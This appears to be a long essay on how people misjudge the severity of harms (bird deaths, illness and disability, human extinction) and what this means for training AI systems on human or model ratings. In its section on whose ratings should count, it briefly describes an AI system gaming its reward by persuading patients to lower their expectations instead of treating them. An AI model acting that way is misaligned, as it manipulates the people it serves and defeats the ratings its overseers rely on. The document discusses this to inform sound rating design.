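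This is a good objection to the bird study as a test of how people value a population. It is less convincing if each bird's death matters in itself, because the large version still had a hundred times as many deaths as the small one. The actual shares also differed a hundredfold, from about 0.02% to 2.4% of 8.5 million birds, but the wording hid most of this difference. Raters who judge an AI system's behavior will often see equally vague phrases, such as "a small number of users".

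Carson's list is convincing evidence that scope insensitivity is not inevitable. But a study could get on the list by showing even a small increase, as long as it was unlikely to be due to chance. The list also includes two of the critics' own experiments, which showed an effect only after Carson or a coauthor reanalyzed the data. Most catastrophes are low-probability risks, which Carson named in 2012 as one of the two main areas where surveys still tend to fail the test, because people understand such risks poorly.

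Carson answers the complaint about moral satisfaction by saying that economists don't care why people would pay, as long as they really would. That may be enough for a court that has to put a price on a loss. But an AI developer needs the amount to grow with the harm, and a payment for moral satisfaction doesn't do that if it is the same for 2,000 deaths as for 200,000, even if people would really pay it.

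In 616 comparisons from 83 studies, Carson and his coauthors found that survey values averaged 89% of values inferred from actual behavior, such as what people spend on traveling to a fishing site. The two sets of values also correlated fairly well, at 0.78. These comparisons were possible because people use the goods and make choices about them, so the results don't show how well people value harms they know only from a description.

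### How large the response should be

Economic theory implies that more of a good thing should not be worth less, but it does not determine how much more people should pay. They may care less about each additional bird, and they have limited money. More is also not always better, since people may welcome a few more wolves but not a great many more.

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, argued that a statistically significant difference is not enough, because the response may still be far too small. Critics of contingent valuation favor an adding-up test. One group says what it would pay for a first good, a second group says what it would pay for another good if it already had and had paid for the first, and a third group says what it would pay for both. The first two amounts should add up to the third. When Desvousges, Mathews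 and Train applied this test to an existing survey about rivers and lakes, the amounts for the parts added up to about three times the amount for the whole.

Carson considers the test logical but hard to carry out, because respondents have to imagine that they already own and have paid for something they do not have. He also mentions an experiment in which students failed the test with coffee and pizza, so people can fail it with ordinary purchases as well as oil spills. Chapman and colleagues, who had designed the river survey, rejected the critics' interpretation of their results. Whitehead has proposed measuring the response as an elasticity, the percentage by which payment rises when the good grows by 1%. The elasticity in the bird study is about 0.02. Economists still have not agreed on a minimum, so they can disagree about whether a survey passes even when they use the same data.

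In *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*, Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017) surveyed people about the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the 2010 blowout of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. They told one group about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and another group about these harms plus injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals and other animals. The average household would pay $136 to prevent the smaller set of harms and $153 to prevent the larger one. The larger figure implies a national total of $17.2 billion. BP settled the governments' claims for damage to natural resources for up to $8.8 billion, so no court ruled on the estimate.

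The amounts moved in the right direction, by about an eighth. We would need to know how bad the additional injuries were to judge whether that is enough, and the survey was supposed to measure that.

### From birds to people

Psychologists have found similar patterns in judgments about human lives. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) uses "psychic numbing" to describe how people who would make great efforts to rescue one identified victim become indifferent to someone who is "one of many". He writes about genocide, where this indifference is especially harmful.

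Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people judged a program that saved a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000, for example, seemed better than saving 4,500 out of 250,000. This result has not held up well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original studies. Three attempts at the first study found the opposite effect, according to FORRT's atlas of replications, where the entry *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* lists the overall outcome as mixed. These experiments varied the number of people at risk and kept the number saved the same, so they don't test directly whether 200,000 deaths seem much worse than 2,000.

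There are two main explanations for why ratings might respond too little to numbers. Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade proposed that people judge by prototype. A respondent who reads about 20,000 dying birds imagines a single bird, perhaps exhausted and covered in oil, and their feeling about this image determines the amount they state. The image doesn't include the number of birds, so the number has little effect unless something draws attention to it.

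The alternative is diminishing sensitivity, a principle from the study of perception. A second candle visibly brightens a dark room, but a hundred-and-first makes no noticeable difference. If people respond to deaths in this way, every tenfold increase adds about the same amount to the rating, as in

rating = log₁₀(number of deaths)

This rule gives 3.30 for 2,000 deaths and 5.30 for 200,000. If payments in the bird study had followed it, the mean would have risen from $80 for 2,000 birds to about $128 for 200,000. The actual mean for 200,000 was $88, and $128 lies above the rough interval calculated earlier. The shoppers' payments therefore rose less with the number of birds than even this logarithm predicts. That fits the prototype explanation better, although Carson's point about the percentages could partly explain why they rose so little.

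The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If sensitivity diminishes in a regular way, developers can estimate the curve and correct for it. If people rate a mental image, there is no such curve to correct, so developers would have to change the description or stop asking people to take the number into account.

### What an optimizer does with flat ratings

Suppose an AI system learns its estimates of harm from people who follow the logarithmic rule, and it chooses the action with the lowest expected harm. It can either kill 2,000 birds for certain or take a 60% chance of killing 200,000. The table shows what it would do, both under this rule and if it instead learned the mean payments from the bird study. It also includes a 90% chance for comparison.

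| Action | Birds lost on average | Expected harm, logarithmic ratings | Expected harm, bird-study payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 2,000 | 2,000 | 3.30 | $80 |
| 60% chance of losing 200,000 | 120,000 | 3.18 | $53 |
| 90% chance of losing 200,000 | 180,000 | 4.77 | $79 |

With logarithmic ratings, the system takes the 60% gamble, even though the gamble kills 120,000 birds on average, 60 times as many as the certain loss. It would accept a chance of the larger disaster of up to 62% with these ratings, and up to about 91% with the bird-study payments. If it counted every bird equally, it would accept a chance of at most 1%.

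The error also affects choices that involve no chance. Two spills that each kill 2,000 birds have a combined logarithmic rating of 6.60, and one spill that kills 200,000 has a rating of 5.30, so a system that adds up the ratings will choose the single spill. A spill that kills exactly one bird has a rating of zero, so the system could cause any number of these without raising the total.

Showing raters both outcomes at once solves part of the problem. Carson reports that when researchers ask the same person about several levels of a good, the person almost always values the higher levels more. Raters who compare two spills for a reward model would probably also prefer the smaller one. But choosing between a certain loss and a gamble requires knowing how much worse the larger spill is, and simple comparisons reveal little about that.

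If the developers know that the ratings are logarithmic, they can convert them back. A rating of 5.30 becomes 10^5.30, or about 200,000 birds, and the gamble's expected harm becomes 120,000 birds, which is the correct figure. But the conversion magnifies mistakes, so a rating that is off by 0.3 gives a number of birds that is off by a factor of two. The developers cannot convert the payments from the bird study into numbers of birds, because the mean payment for 20,000 birds was lower than the mean for 2,000.

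Another option is to ask people only how bad one death is and have the system multiply by the number of deaths. This ensures that the estimate rises with the death toll, but it assumes that the harm of a disaster is the sum of individual harms. Losing the last 2,000 birds of a species is arguably much worse than losing 2,000 out of millions, and ratings of human extinction raise the same question of whether the harm exceeds that sum. Somebody still has to judge the outcome as a whole.

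### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so it matters whether the models respond to scope better than people do. Alexander and Kling (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Validity Without Ground Truth*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI a published contingent valuation survey about water quality in American rivers. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a cleanup that would add between $20 and $3,000 to its annual taxes. The advisory role makes the test stricter, because an adviser whose recommendations value a larger cleanup less than a smaller one has made a mistake, whereas a person with those values may just have odd preferences.

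The weakest models' votes gave no usable value for the cleanup, so nobody could check whether that value grew with the cleanup's size. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, including when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price.

The models did well when one plan clearly did everything another did, and more, in the same area. A harder test compared a cleanup of the household's own watershed with a cleanup of a region that contained it and was about 25 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the watershed in five of eight comparisons. In the only statistically significant reversal, Sonnet 4.5 valued the region at $919 and the watershed at $1,620. The two newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that could be scored.

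A model passed as long as its value did not fall when the area grew. For a moderate improvement at an income of $75,000, both of the newest models valued the region about 27% more than the local watershed. People in the original survey gave about $300 for the region and $316 for their own watershed, so the models were no less sensitive to area than people. An increase of 27% is still small for 25 times the area, though a proportional increase would be too much to expect because there are good reasons to care more about a nearby river. Alexander and Kling stress that passing shows that a model's values are coherent, not that they are correct. A model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, or because it was trained on the economics literature and learned which answers pass.

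The values also depended on the form of the question. When the researchers asked for a maximum payment instead of a vote, reasoning before answering raised Haiku 4.5's values by a factor of 2.8 and GPT-4o's by a factor of 2.3. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that models' scores for the same text also change with the design of the rating scale, especially when they rate toxicity. More reasoning reduced this effect in open models.

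Models can also overreact to a description of harm. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, a 2026 comparison of people and models, included a scenario about banning a controversial social media user to prevent harm. When the text spelled out the consequences, people's preferences shifted moderately, but some models completely reversed theirs. A mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" was enough to fully reverse the preferences of models from the GPT-4 and Claude families. A rater that reacts this strongly to a vivid phrase and only slightly to a 25-fold difference in size would train an AI system to respond more to how a disaster is described than to its size.

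## Rating illness and disability before and after living with them

Health economists ask healthy people to rate blindness or depression from a description, and people who live with those conditions can rate them too. Researchers can therefore compare described and experienced outcomes directly. This wasn't possible with the oil-spill payments, because the victims were mostly birds and otters.

### From ratings to quality-adjusted life years

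A health service that can't afford every treatment needs a common unit to compare, for example, a hip replacement that relieves pain with a heart drug that may prolong life. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), calculated by multiplying length of life by its quality. Balázs and Brodszky (2026) explain in *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* that 1 on the quality scale is full health, 0 is equal to being dead, and negative values are for states worse than death. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs.

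The quality figure often comes from a questionnaire called EQ-5D. Its three-level version covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each can involve no problems, some problems or severe problems, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible states, according to *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* (2022). Researchers have a sample of people rate some of these states and then use regression to estimate a value for every one. There are three common ways to get a rating:

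- On a visual analog scale, the person marks a point between the worst and the best imaginable health.
- In a time trade-off, the person says how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in the state. An answer of seven years gives 0.7.
- In a standard gamble, the person imagines a treatment that either cures them or kills them at once, and states the highest risk of death they would accept. An answer of 30% gives 0.7.

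The time trade-off and the standard gamble measure how much worse one outcome is than another, which the labels in ReQueST did not. The raters are usually members of the general public imagining the health state. So when a patient fills in the questionnaire during a drug trial, the value attached to the answers tends to come from people who have never been in that condition.

### How far patients and the public disagree

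In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) reports a meta-analysis of 30 studies, conducted with A. M. Stiggelbout. Patients rated health states 0.20 standard deviations higher than non-patients did, so the average patient's rating is higher than about 58% of non-patients' ratings.

The gap between patients' and non-patients' ratings depended on what the patients were rating. When both groups rated a written description, the gap was 0.14 standard deviations. When patients rated their own health and non-patients rated a description of it, the gap was 0.67 standard deviations, meaning the average patient's rating was higher than about 75% of non-patients' ratings. In time trade-off studies that made this second comparison, the gap was 0.24 on the QALY scale, or 2.4 QALYs over ten years. Being ill apparently changes how people rate their own health much more than how they rate a description.

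These larger figures are uncertain. The 0.67 comes from six estimates and the 0.24 from three, and the contrast between rating one's own health and rating a description is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Doctors, carers and others close to patients gave ratings about as high as the patients' own, perhaps because they had seen what the illness was like. The standard gamble showed no difference between patients and non-patients.

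An earlier paper by Dolders and colleagues, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no significant gap. Peeters objects that it treated several ratings from the same sample as independent, and included studies that took the public's values from a formula instead of asking a separate group. The analysis also covered only 11 studies. This makes the newer result more convincing, but *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* (2022) still describes the question as unsettled.

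Researchers have found larger gaps when they ask about happiness. *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the wellbeing research group Happier Lives Institute, describes two such comparisons.

| Condition and scale | Healthy people's own rating | Patients' own rating | What healthy people expected of life with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney dialysis, mood from −2 to +2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
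| Chronic illnesses such as diabetes and epilepsy, happiness from 1 to 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

Patients make a similar mistake about health, overestimating how much it would improve their lives. The dialysis patients thought their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy, but healthy people reported only 0.8. In another study, kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, and a year later they reported a gain of 15. People who have been ill for many years judge full health almost as if they knew it only from a description.

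*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) discusses several explanations for the gap. One is that a brief description means different things to different people. For example, a patient with a spinal cord injury took a question about walking to include getting around in a wheelchair. Another explanation is that healthy people imagine going blind rather than being blind, so they rate the shock of the change and overlook the years afterward, when people learn new skills and take up other activities.

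Some of the gap may also arise because the people worst affected by an illness are unable or unwilling to take part in surveys, which would make life with that illness look better than it is. In a Swedish survey of 46,169 people, about 0.1% reported the worst level of mobility, so the estimated value of being confined to bed depended on a few dozen people well enough to respond.

### Mental illness and chronic pain

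Healthy people don't always overestimate how bad an illness is. Brazier and colleagues describe a study that compared how 3,376 patients with eight conditions rated their own health with how 2,997 members of the public rated health states from descriptions. Problems with mobility and pain lowered the patients' ratings less than the public's, but anxiety and depression lowered them more. Large surveys in Sweden and China found that anxiety and depression had the greatest effect on people's ratings of their own health. The meta-analysis by Peeters excluded mental illness, so its average doesn't reflect this exception.

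A likely reason is that a person can get used to a wheelchair and stop thinking about it for much of the day, whereas depression affects thinking itself. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study in which people instead expected others to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia. Anxiety and depression are also hard to imagine for someone who has had neither, and describing them as "severe" in a questionnaire does little to help.

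The evidence on chronic pain is less consistent. According to the Happier Lives Institute, people probably underestimate how bad it is because they judge a condition by its initial severity and neglect how long it lasts. In one study it cites, people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. Pain was also the most important of the five dimensions in 3,376 German patients' ratings of their own health, but they gave it less weight than the public did.

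If raters exaggerated every harm by the same factor, an AI system that learned from them would still rank harms correctly. But overrating paralysis and underrating depression can reverse the ranking. A system trained on such ratings might accept depression in many people to prevent paralysis in a few, even if the people affected would judge depression to be worse.

### Why people mispredict their feelings

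Affective forecasting means predicting how one will feel if some event happens. People almost always predict correctly whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they tend to misjudge how strong it will be and how long it will last. Psychologists use the term "impact bias" for the tendency to overestimate both.

One cause is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much other things will affect us. A football fan imagining the day after a big win thinks about the game and forgets the work deadline and the car that needs fixing. When researchers had fans list what else they would be doing that week, the fans' predictions became more moderate but were still too extreme.

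Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, proposed another cause. People have a "psychological immune system", a set of habits such as rationalizing and finding excuses, that makes bad events easier to bear. It works best when they don't notice it, so they leave it out of their predictions, an error the paper calls immune neglect. Because these habits ease bad feelings but have little effect on good ones, immune neglect should cause errors only in predictions about bad events.

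The first study asked students at the University of Texas to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. It then compared predictions about romance with reports from other students who had experienced it.

| Event | Students who predicted | Their happiness now | Predicted happiness | Reported by students with recent experience | Reported by students with older experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
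| Two months after a breakup | 194 | 5.27 | 3.89 | 5.42 | 5.46 |
| Six months into a relationship | 334 | 5.17 | 5.79 | 5.91 | 5.71 |

Students expected a breakup to leave them much less happy, but those who had been through one were as happy as those who hadn't. Predictions about a new relationship were accurate. Immune neglect implies this asymmetry, but the study compared different people, and some of those who reported a breakup had presumably wanted it.

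Gilbert and colleagues therefore studied an event that almost nobody wants. They asked 33 assistant professors how happy they would be after failing to get tenure, a permanent post. The predictions for the first five years averaged 3.42. Former colleagues who had failed to get tenure in the previous five years reported 4.71, but there were only seven of them. For the following five years, the professors predicted 4.97, close to the 5.23 that people reported. The professors did expect to recover, but more slowly than people actually did.

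Permanence may even help people adapt. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study of patients after an ostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through the abdomen. Patients whose ostomy was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than those whose ostomy was permanent, perhaps because they kept waiting for their old lives to return. If this holds more widely, people may overestimate lasting unhappiness most when an outcome is irreversible but survivable.

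### The dispute over measurement

In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that the usual procedure for measuring the bias exaggerates it. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. If people understood the first question as "how will you feel about the event?", the two answers measure different things.

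Levine and colleagues tested this with the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, 394 students with a preferred candidate predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won, on a scale from 1 to 9. John McCain's supporters predicted about 3, whether the question was about their happiness in general or their feelings about the result. A few days after Obama won, McCain supporters asked about their general happiness were much happier than they had predicted, while those asked about the result felt as bad as they had predicted. Across supporters of both candidates, predictions correlated with later feelings at 0.89 for the question about the result and 0.30 for the question about general happiness.

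In a separate study, Levine and colleagues asked 99 students a general question about a future election and then asked how they had interpreted it. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% said the question was about their feelings when thinking of the result.

Clarifying the question made predictions more accurate. Before an exam, students predicted their general happiness in the week after a disappointing grade. Some first answered a separate question about their feelings toward the grade, which made it clear that the general question was about something else. Among students who got a lower grade than expected, this reduced the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63. The remaining error was still significant, so confusion about the question explained much but not all of the bias.

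Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The table shows how far predictions exceeded later feelings, in standard deviations.

| Question about actual feelings | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| In general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| About the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 differed significantly from zero. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, reversed the direction of some effects, and included experiments designed to remove the bias. They also suggested that focalism could explain the misreading, because people who expect an event to dominate their lives will take a general question to be about it.

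In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues reported that Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the disputed studies. These are moderate biases, so the claim that people accurately predict their feelings about events depends heavily on how one classifies a few studies. The difference between general questions after a delay and the other kinds remained after the corrections. Levine and colleagues also found that students who cared more about the election were no more likely to misread the question, which counts against focalism as the explanation.

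Another experiment varied the delay before people rated their feelings. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. They averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the whole article and answered at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered two questions about how well written and engaging the article was gave an average of 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The predictions were roughly right immediately after reading but much too high two minutes later.

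Patel and Urry, in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024), report that some later studies find overestimates of future emotion, some find underestimates and others find accurate predictions. They suggest that the kind of emotion measured may explain part of the variation, but nobody has yet tested this systematically. The evidence best supports a narrower claim than the original one, that people often predict fairly well how they will feel when they are thinking about an event, but overestimate how much it will affect the rest of their lives.

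The dispute also affects the health results. A healthy person who predicts a mood of −0.4 on dialysis may be predicting how they would feel about being on dialysis, not their general mood. This can't easily explain the gap in time trade-offs, where people answer in years of life instead of rating mood.

Levine and colleagues argue that feelings about an event are often a better guide to decisions than everyday mood. In one study, people kept electronic diaries of their mood before and after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Their everyday mood was the same a few months after the attacks as a few months before, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks. If developers used everyday mood to measure severity, an AI system would learn that the attacks had done these people almost no harm. The diaries also came only from people who were still alive. Reports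 from people who have lived through an event are therefore a useful check on judgments made from a description, but they aren't necessarily right.

Anyone who collects severity judgments for an AI system has to decide whether to ask about the event or about life afterward. "How bad would this be?" could mean either, and the answers used to train a reward model don't indicate which one each rater had in mind.

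### Asking someone who has been through it

If imagination is unreliable, people can ask someone who has had the experience. Gilbert and his coauthors tested this approach with five-minute speed dates in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). According to TIME, each woman received one of two kinds of information before her date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his age, height and favorite movie. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. The women who saw only the rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately.

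A second experiment, on how students would react to an evaluation by their peers, had the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports an improvement of 30 to 60 percent. The samples were small, with 25 people in the dating experiment and 88 in the other. Participants in both experiments wrongly believed that the description would have helped them more, so raters may resist this remedy even where it works.

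The method needs an adviser who has been through a very similar event, and here the adviser had dated the same man. Nobody has lived through an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. Survivors of earlier epidemics and wars can give some useful description of grief, hunger and fear, but they can't describe what happens when every country collapses at once and no outside help arrives. To apply their reports to a disaster a thousand times larger, someone would have to judge how the harm grows with scale, which people do badly. Survivors' reports also exclude the people who died, and human extinction would leave no survivors. Developers can try to simulate the missing experience, as RLHS does.

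### Whose rating should count

When patients and the public disagree, a decision can depend on whose ratings are used. Suppose the public values life with a certain disability at 0.60 and people who have it value their own lives at 0.84, a gap of the size found in the time trade-off studies.

| Decision | QALYs gained, public's rating | QALYs gained, patients' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cure one person for ten years | 4.0 | 1.6 |
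| Keep one person with the disability alive for ten more years | 6.0 | 8.4 |

The patients' rating makes a cure look less valuable and saving a disabled person's life look more valuable, so neither rating favors disabled people in every decision.

Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed the published arguments and concluded that experience is probably the most accurate source, though they leave the question open. Patients know details that a description leaves out. A healthy person may think paralysis of one side of the body is about as bad with the loss of speech as without it, because both sound terrible, but being able to speak makes a great difference to someone living with either condition. Healthy raters thus give similar ratings to severe conditions that differ greatly, much as the shoppers gave similar answers for very different numbers of dead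 birds.

The main argument for using the public's ratings is that the public pays for health care. It is also unclear what patients' ratings mean, because a single number doesn't show how a patient arrived at it. *Adaptation and illness severity* (2023) points out that when people adapt, they change while their circumstances stay the same. Someone who has learned to read Braille and found a new career has a better life than a healthy rater would expect, so the higher rating is better information. Someone who has stopped hoping to leave the house may give the same rating because they now expect less. Brazier and colleagues mention older people who rate their health against what is normal for their age, and patients who compare themselves with other patients.

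Not everyone adapts to a disability. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (2024) notes that some people's wellbeing declines for years after a disability begins. Patients' average rating can therefore hide the people who never recovered.

One compromise is to tell healthy raters what patients report and then let them judge. For *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022) held six focus groups with 30 members of the British public. The participants were surprised that decisions about health care relied on ratings of imagined states. They thought ratings from experience were more accurate, though possibly biased, and they wanted researchers to inform the public without steering its answers. Informed raters could count patients' new skills as a real improvement and discount the effect of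 lowered hopes, but only if researchers also ask patients why they gave their ratings.

That distinction matters more when a system optimizes for the ratings. A survey of patients who have lowered their expectations only records the change. An AI system rewarded for patients' later ratings could raise its score by persuading them to expect less, without treating anyone. Ratings given beforehand are harder to manipulate because the healthy rater's standards are fixed before the system acts, but they still contain all the errors people make when they imagine a life they have never lived.

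## Judging how bad human extinction would be

Human extinction would leave nobody to correct our idea of it, in the way that patients can correct a healthy person's idea of life on dialysis. Researchers can still test whether people's judgments of extinction change with how it is described. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) did this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with about 2,500 people, including members of the British and American public and Oxford University students.

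### The comparison of three outcomes

The main question adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

People who ranked A best and C worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the difference between B and C as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Parfit's second outcome was a nuclear war that killed 99% of people. The researchers lowered this to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

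In a world of 8 billion people, B kills 6.4 billion and C kills another 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only deaths will say the first difference is greater. Someone who chooses the second must think that extinction destroys something besides the people alive at the time, and that this loss is at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths.

The question measures only whether a person thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as the 80% catastrophe. If N is the badness of that catastrophe and E is the badness of extinction, choosing the second difference means that E − N > N, or E > 2N. Someone who thinks extinction is 2.1 times as bad gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is a million times as bad.

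Each participant saw one version of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
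| Very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These shares exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order. In the basic version, 17% of the British participants, 12% of the Americans and a third of the students did so. Among the British and American public, the share was significantly higher in every variant than in the basic version, except for sterilization in the American sample.

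The last column comes from 71 people whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, meaning threats of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's potential. All of them named reducing this risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may motivate such people. Joining these groups could also lead people to find extinction uniquely bad, since members read many arguments for that view.

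### What the shifts show

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences because they feel strongly for the victims. The researchers included the zebra and sterilization versions to weaken this focus on immediate harm.

The results of both versions could have other explanations. People usually hear about threatened animals as species, so the word "zebra" may make them think of conservation as well as reduce their sympathy for individuals. Nobody dies in the sterilization version, so grief for the dead can't explain why most people still said that the first difference was greater, but sympathy for people who can no longer have children might.

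Participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from the loss of most people and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. They could have worked out the second part from the basic description, but the first part is a factual assumption that some of them may not have made. Someone who expects civilization to collapse for good after losing 80% of its people has much less reason to see a large gap between B and C. The reminder also had "the long-term consequences" in bold, which hinted at what the researchers had in mind. The researchers did not ask people to picture the victims in any of the five versions.

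The very good future is a different kind of change because it alters the outcome. Survivors would eventually live without war, crime or depression for a very long time. Losing that is worse than losing an ordinary future, so a person can consistently give one answer here and another in the basic version, where participants had to supply their own forecast. A separate survey of 183 Americans in the same paper found that people expected the future to be roughly as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to rate extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.51).

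Because the researchers assigned people to versions at random, the differences between versions give a rough idea of what it takes to change people's answers.

| Finds extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Without any prompting | 23% | 19% |
| Only after a reminder of the future | 27% | 21% |
| Only if the future would be very good | 26% | 27% |
| Not even then | 23% | 33% |

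This breakdown assumes that no version moved anyone in the opposite direction, and the experiment can't test that because nobody answered twice. The breakdown still suggests that people gave the common answer for several different reasons.

### Yudkowsky's "different mode of thinking"

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed that extinction makes people think in an unusual way. He started from the psychological principle that people evaluate descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Extinction includes the death of one's own family and the destruction of Paris. But the phrase "extinction of humanity" usually appears in novels and philosophy books, so he argued that people who would be horrified by either of those losses discuss it calmly. He had heard people who would never hurt a child say that maybe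 humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He thought that numbers far beyond any recorded disaster, such as 500 million deaths, might have a similar effect.

His evidence was his own experience of such conversations. Most of the chapter reviews experiments on other topics, but he called this claim "only an anecdotal observation" and noted that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

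The later experiments support the principle better than the claim he based on it. Answers depended heavily on the description, but most people still cared about the deaths when everyone died. In the survey of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and on average they rated the need to prevent it 6.0 out of 7. If Schubert and colleagues are right, the typical participant thought about extinction much as they would about any other mass killing.

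Yudkowsky's description may fit a minority of people. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good or bad. Between 66% and 70% said bad, 7% to 9% said good, and 21% to 27% said neither. The question said that "no human being will ever live anymore" and did not mention anyone dying, but most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. Anyone who pictured that and answered "neither" was treating billions of deaths as morally neutral, as Yudkowsky described.

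He also warned that higher stakes do not make people reason better. Experiments on other biases had commonly found that rewards did not remove them, including one experiment that offered participants the equivalent of three months' salary. Developers therefore shouldn't expect much better ratings of extinction from paying raters more or telling them the task is important.

### Severity and priorities

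Coleman and colleagues also examined whether people's beliefs about extinction affect what they want society to do. When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

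The researchers then tried to make the severity more apparent. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be to deserve the highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so people responded to the larger stakes. But when participants divided limited resources between extinction and other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups' averages of 0.54 and 0.64 did not differ significantly.

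In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply a disaster's probability by its severity, and most passed the practice questions. They then gave extinction about the same priority as people without the training (−0.69 and −0.68). They may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or they may have reasoned this way already. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and may not follow from their beliefs about severity and probability. An AI system that multiplied probability by these people's severity ratings could therefore arrive at priorities they reject.

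### Whether the common answer is a mistake

A rating is mistaken if the rater would withdraw it after learning the relevant facts and considering everything they think matters. If two people still disagree after doing both, their disagreement is about values.

Philosophers disagree about what would make human extinction bad. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the state is bad as well, because it rules out everything that future people would have experienced and achieved. A catastrophe that kills everyone is bad on both views, but if everyone freely decided not to have children, the resulting extinction would be bad only on further-loss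 views. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held a further-loss view, considered such a decision "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Counting the people who might yet live can make the further loss enormous. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people if humanity lasts another 10 million years with a constant population. Extinction is 1.25 times as bad as the 80% catastrophe if only deaths count, but about 78,000 times as bad if each future life counts as much as a life lost today and the survivors of the catastrophe would go on to have this future.

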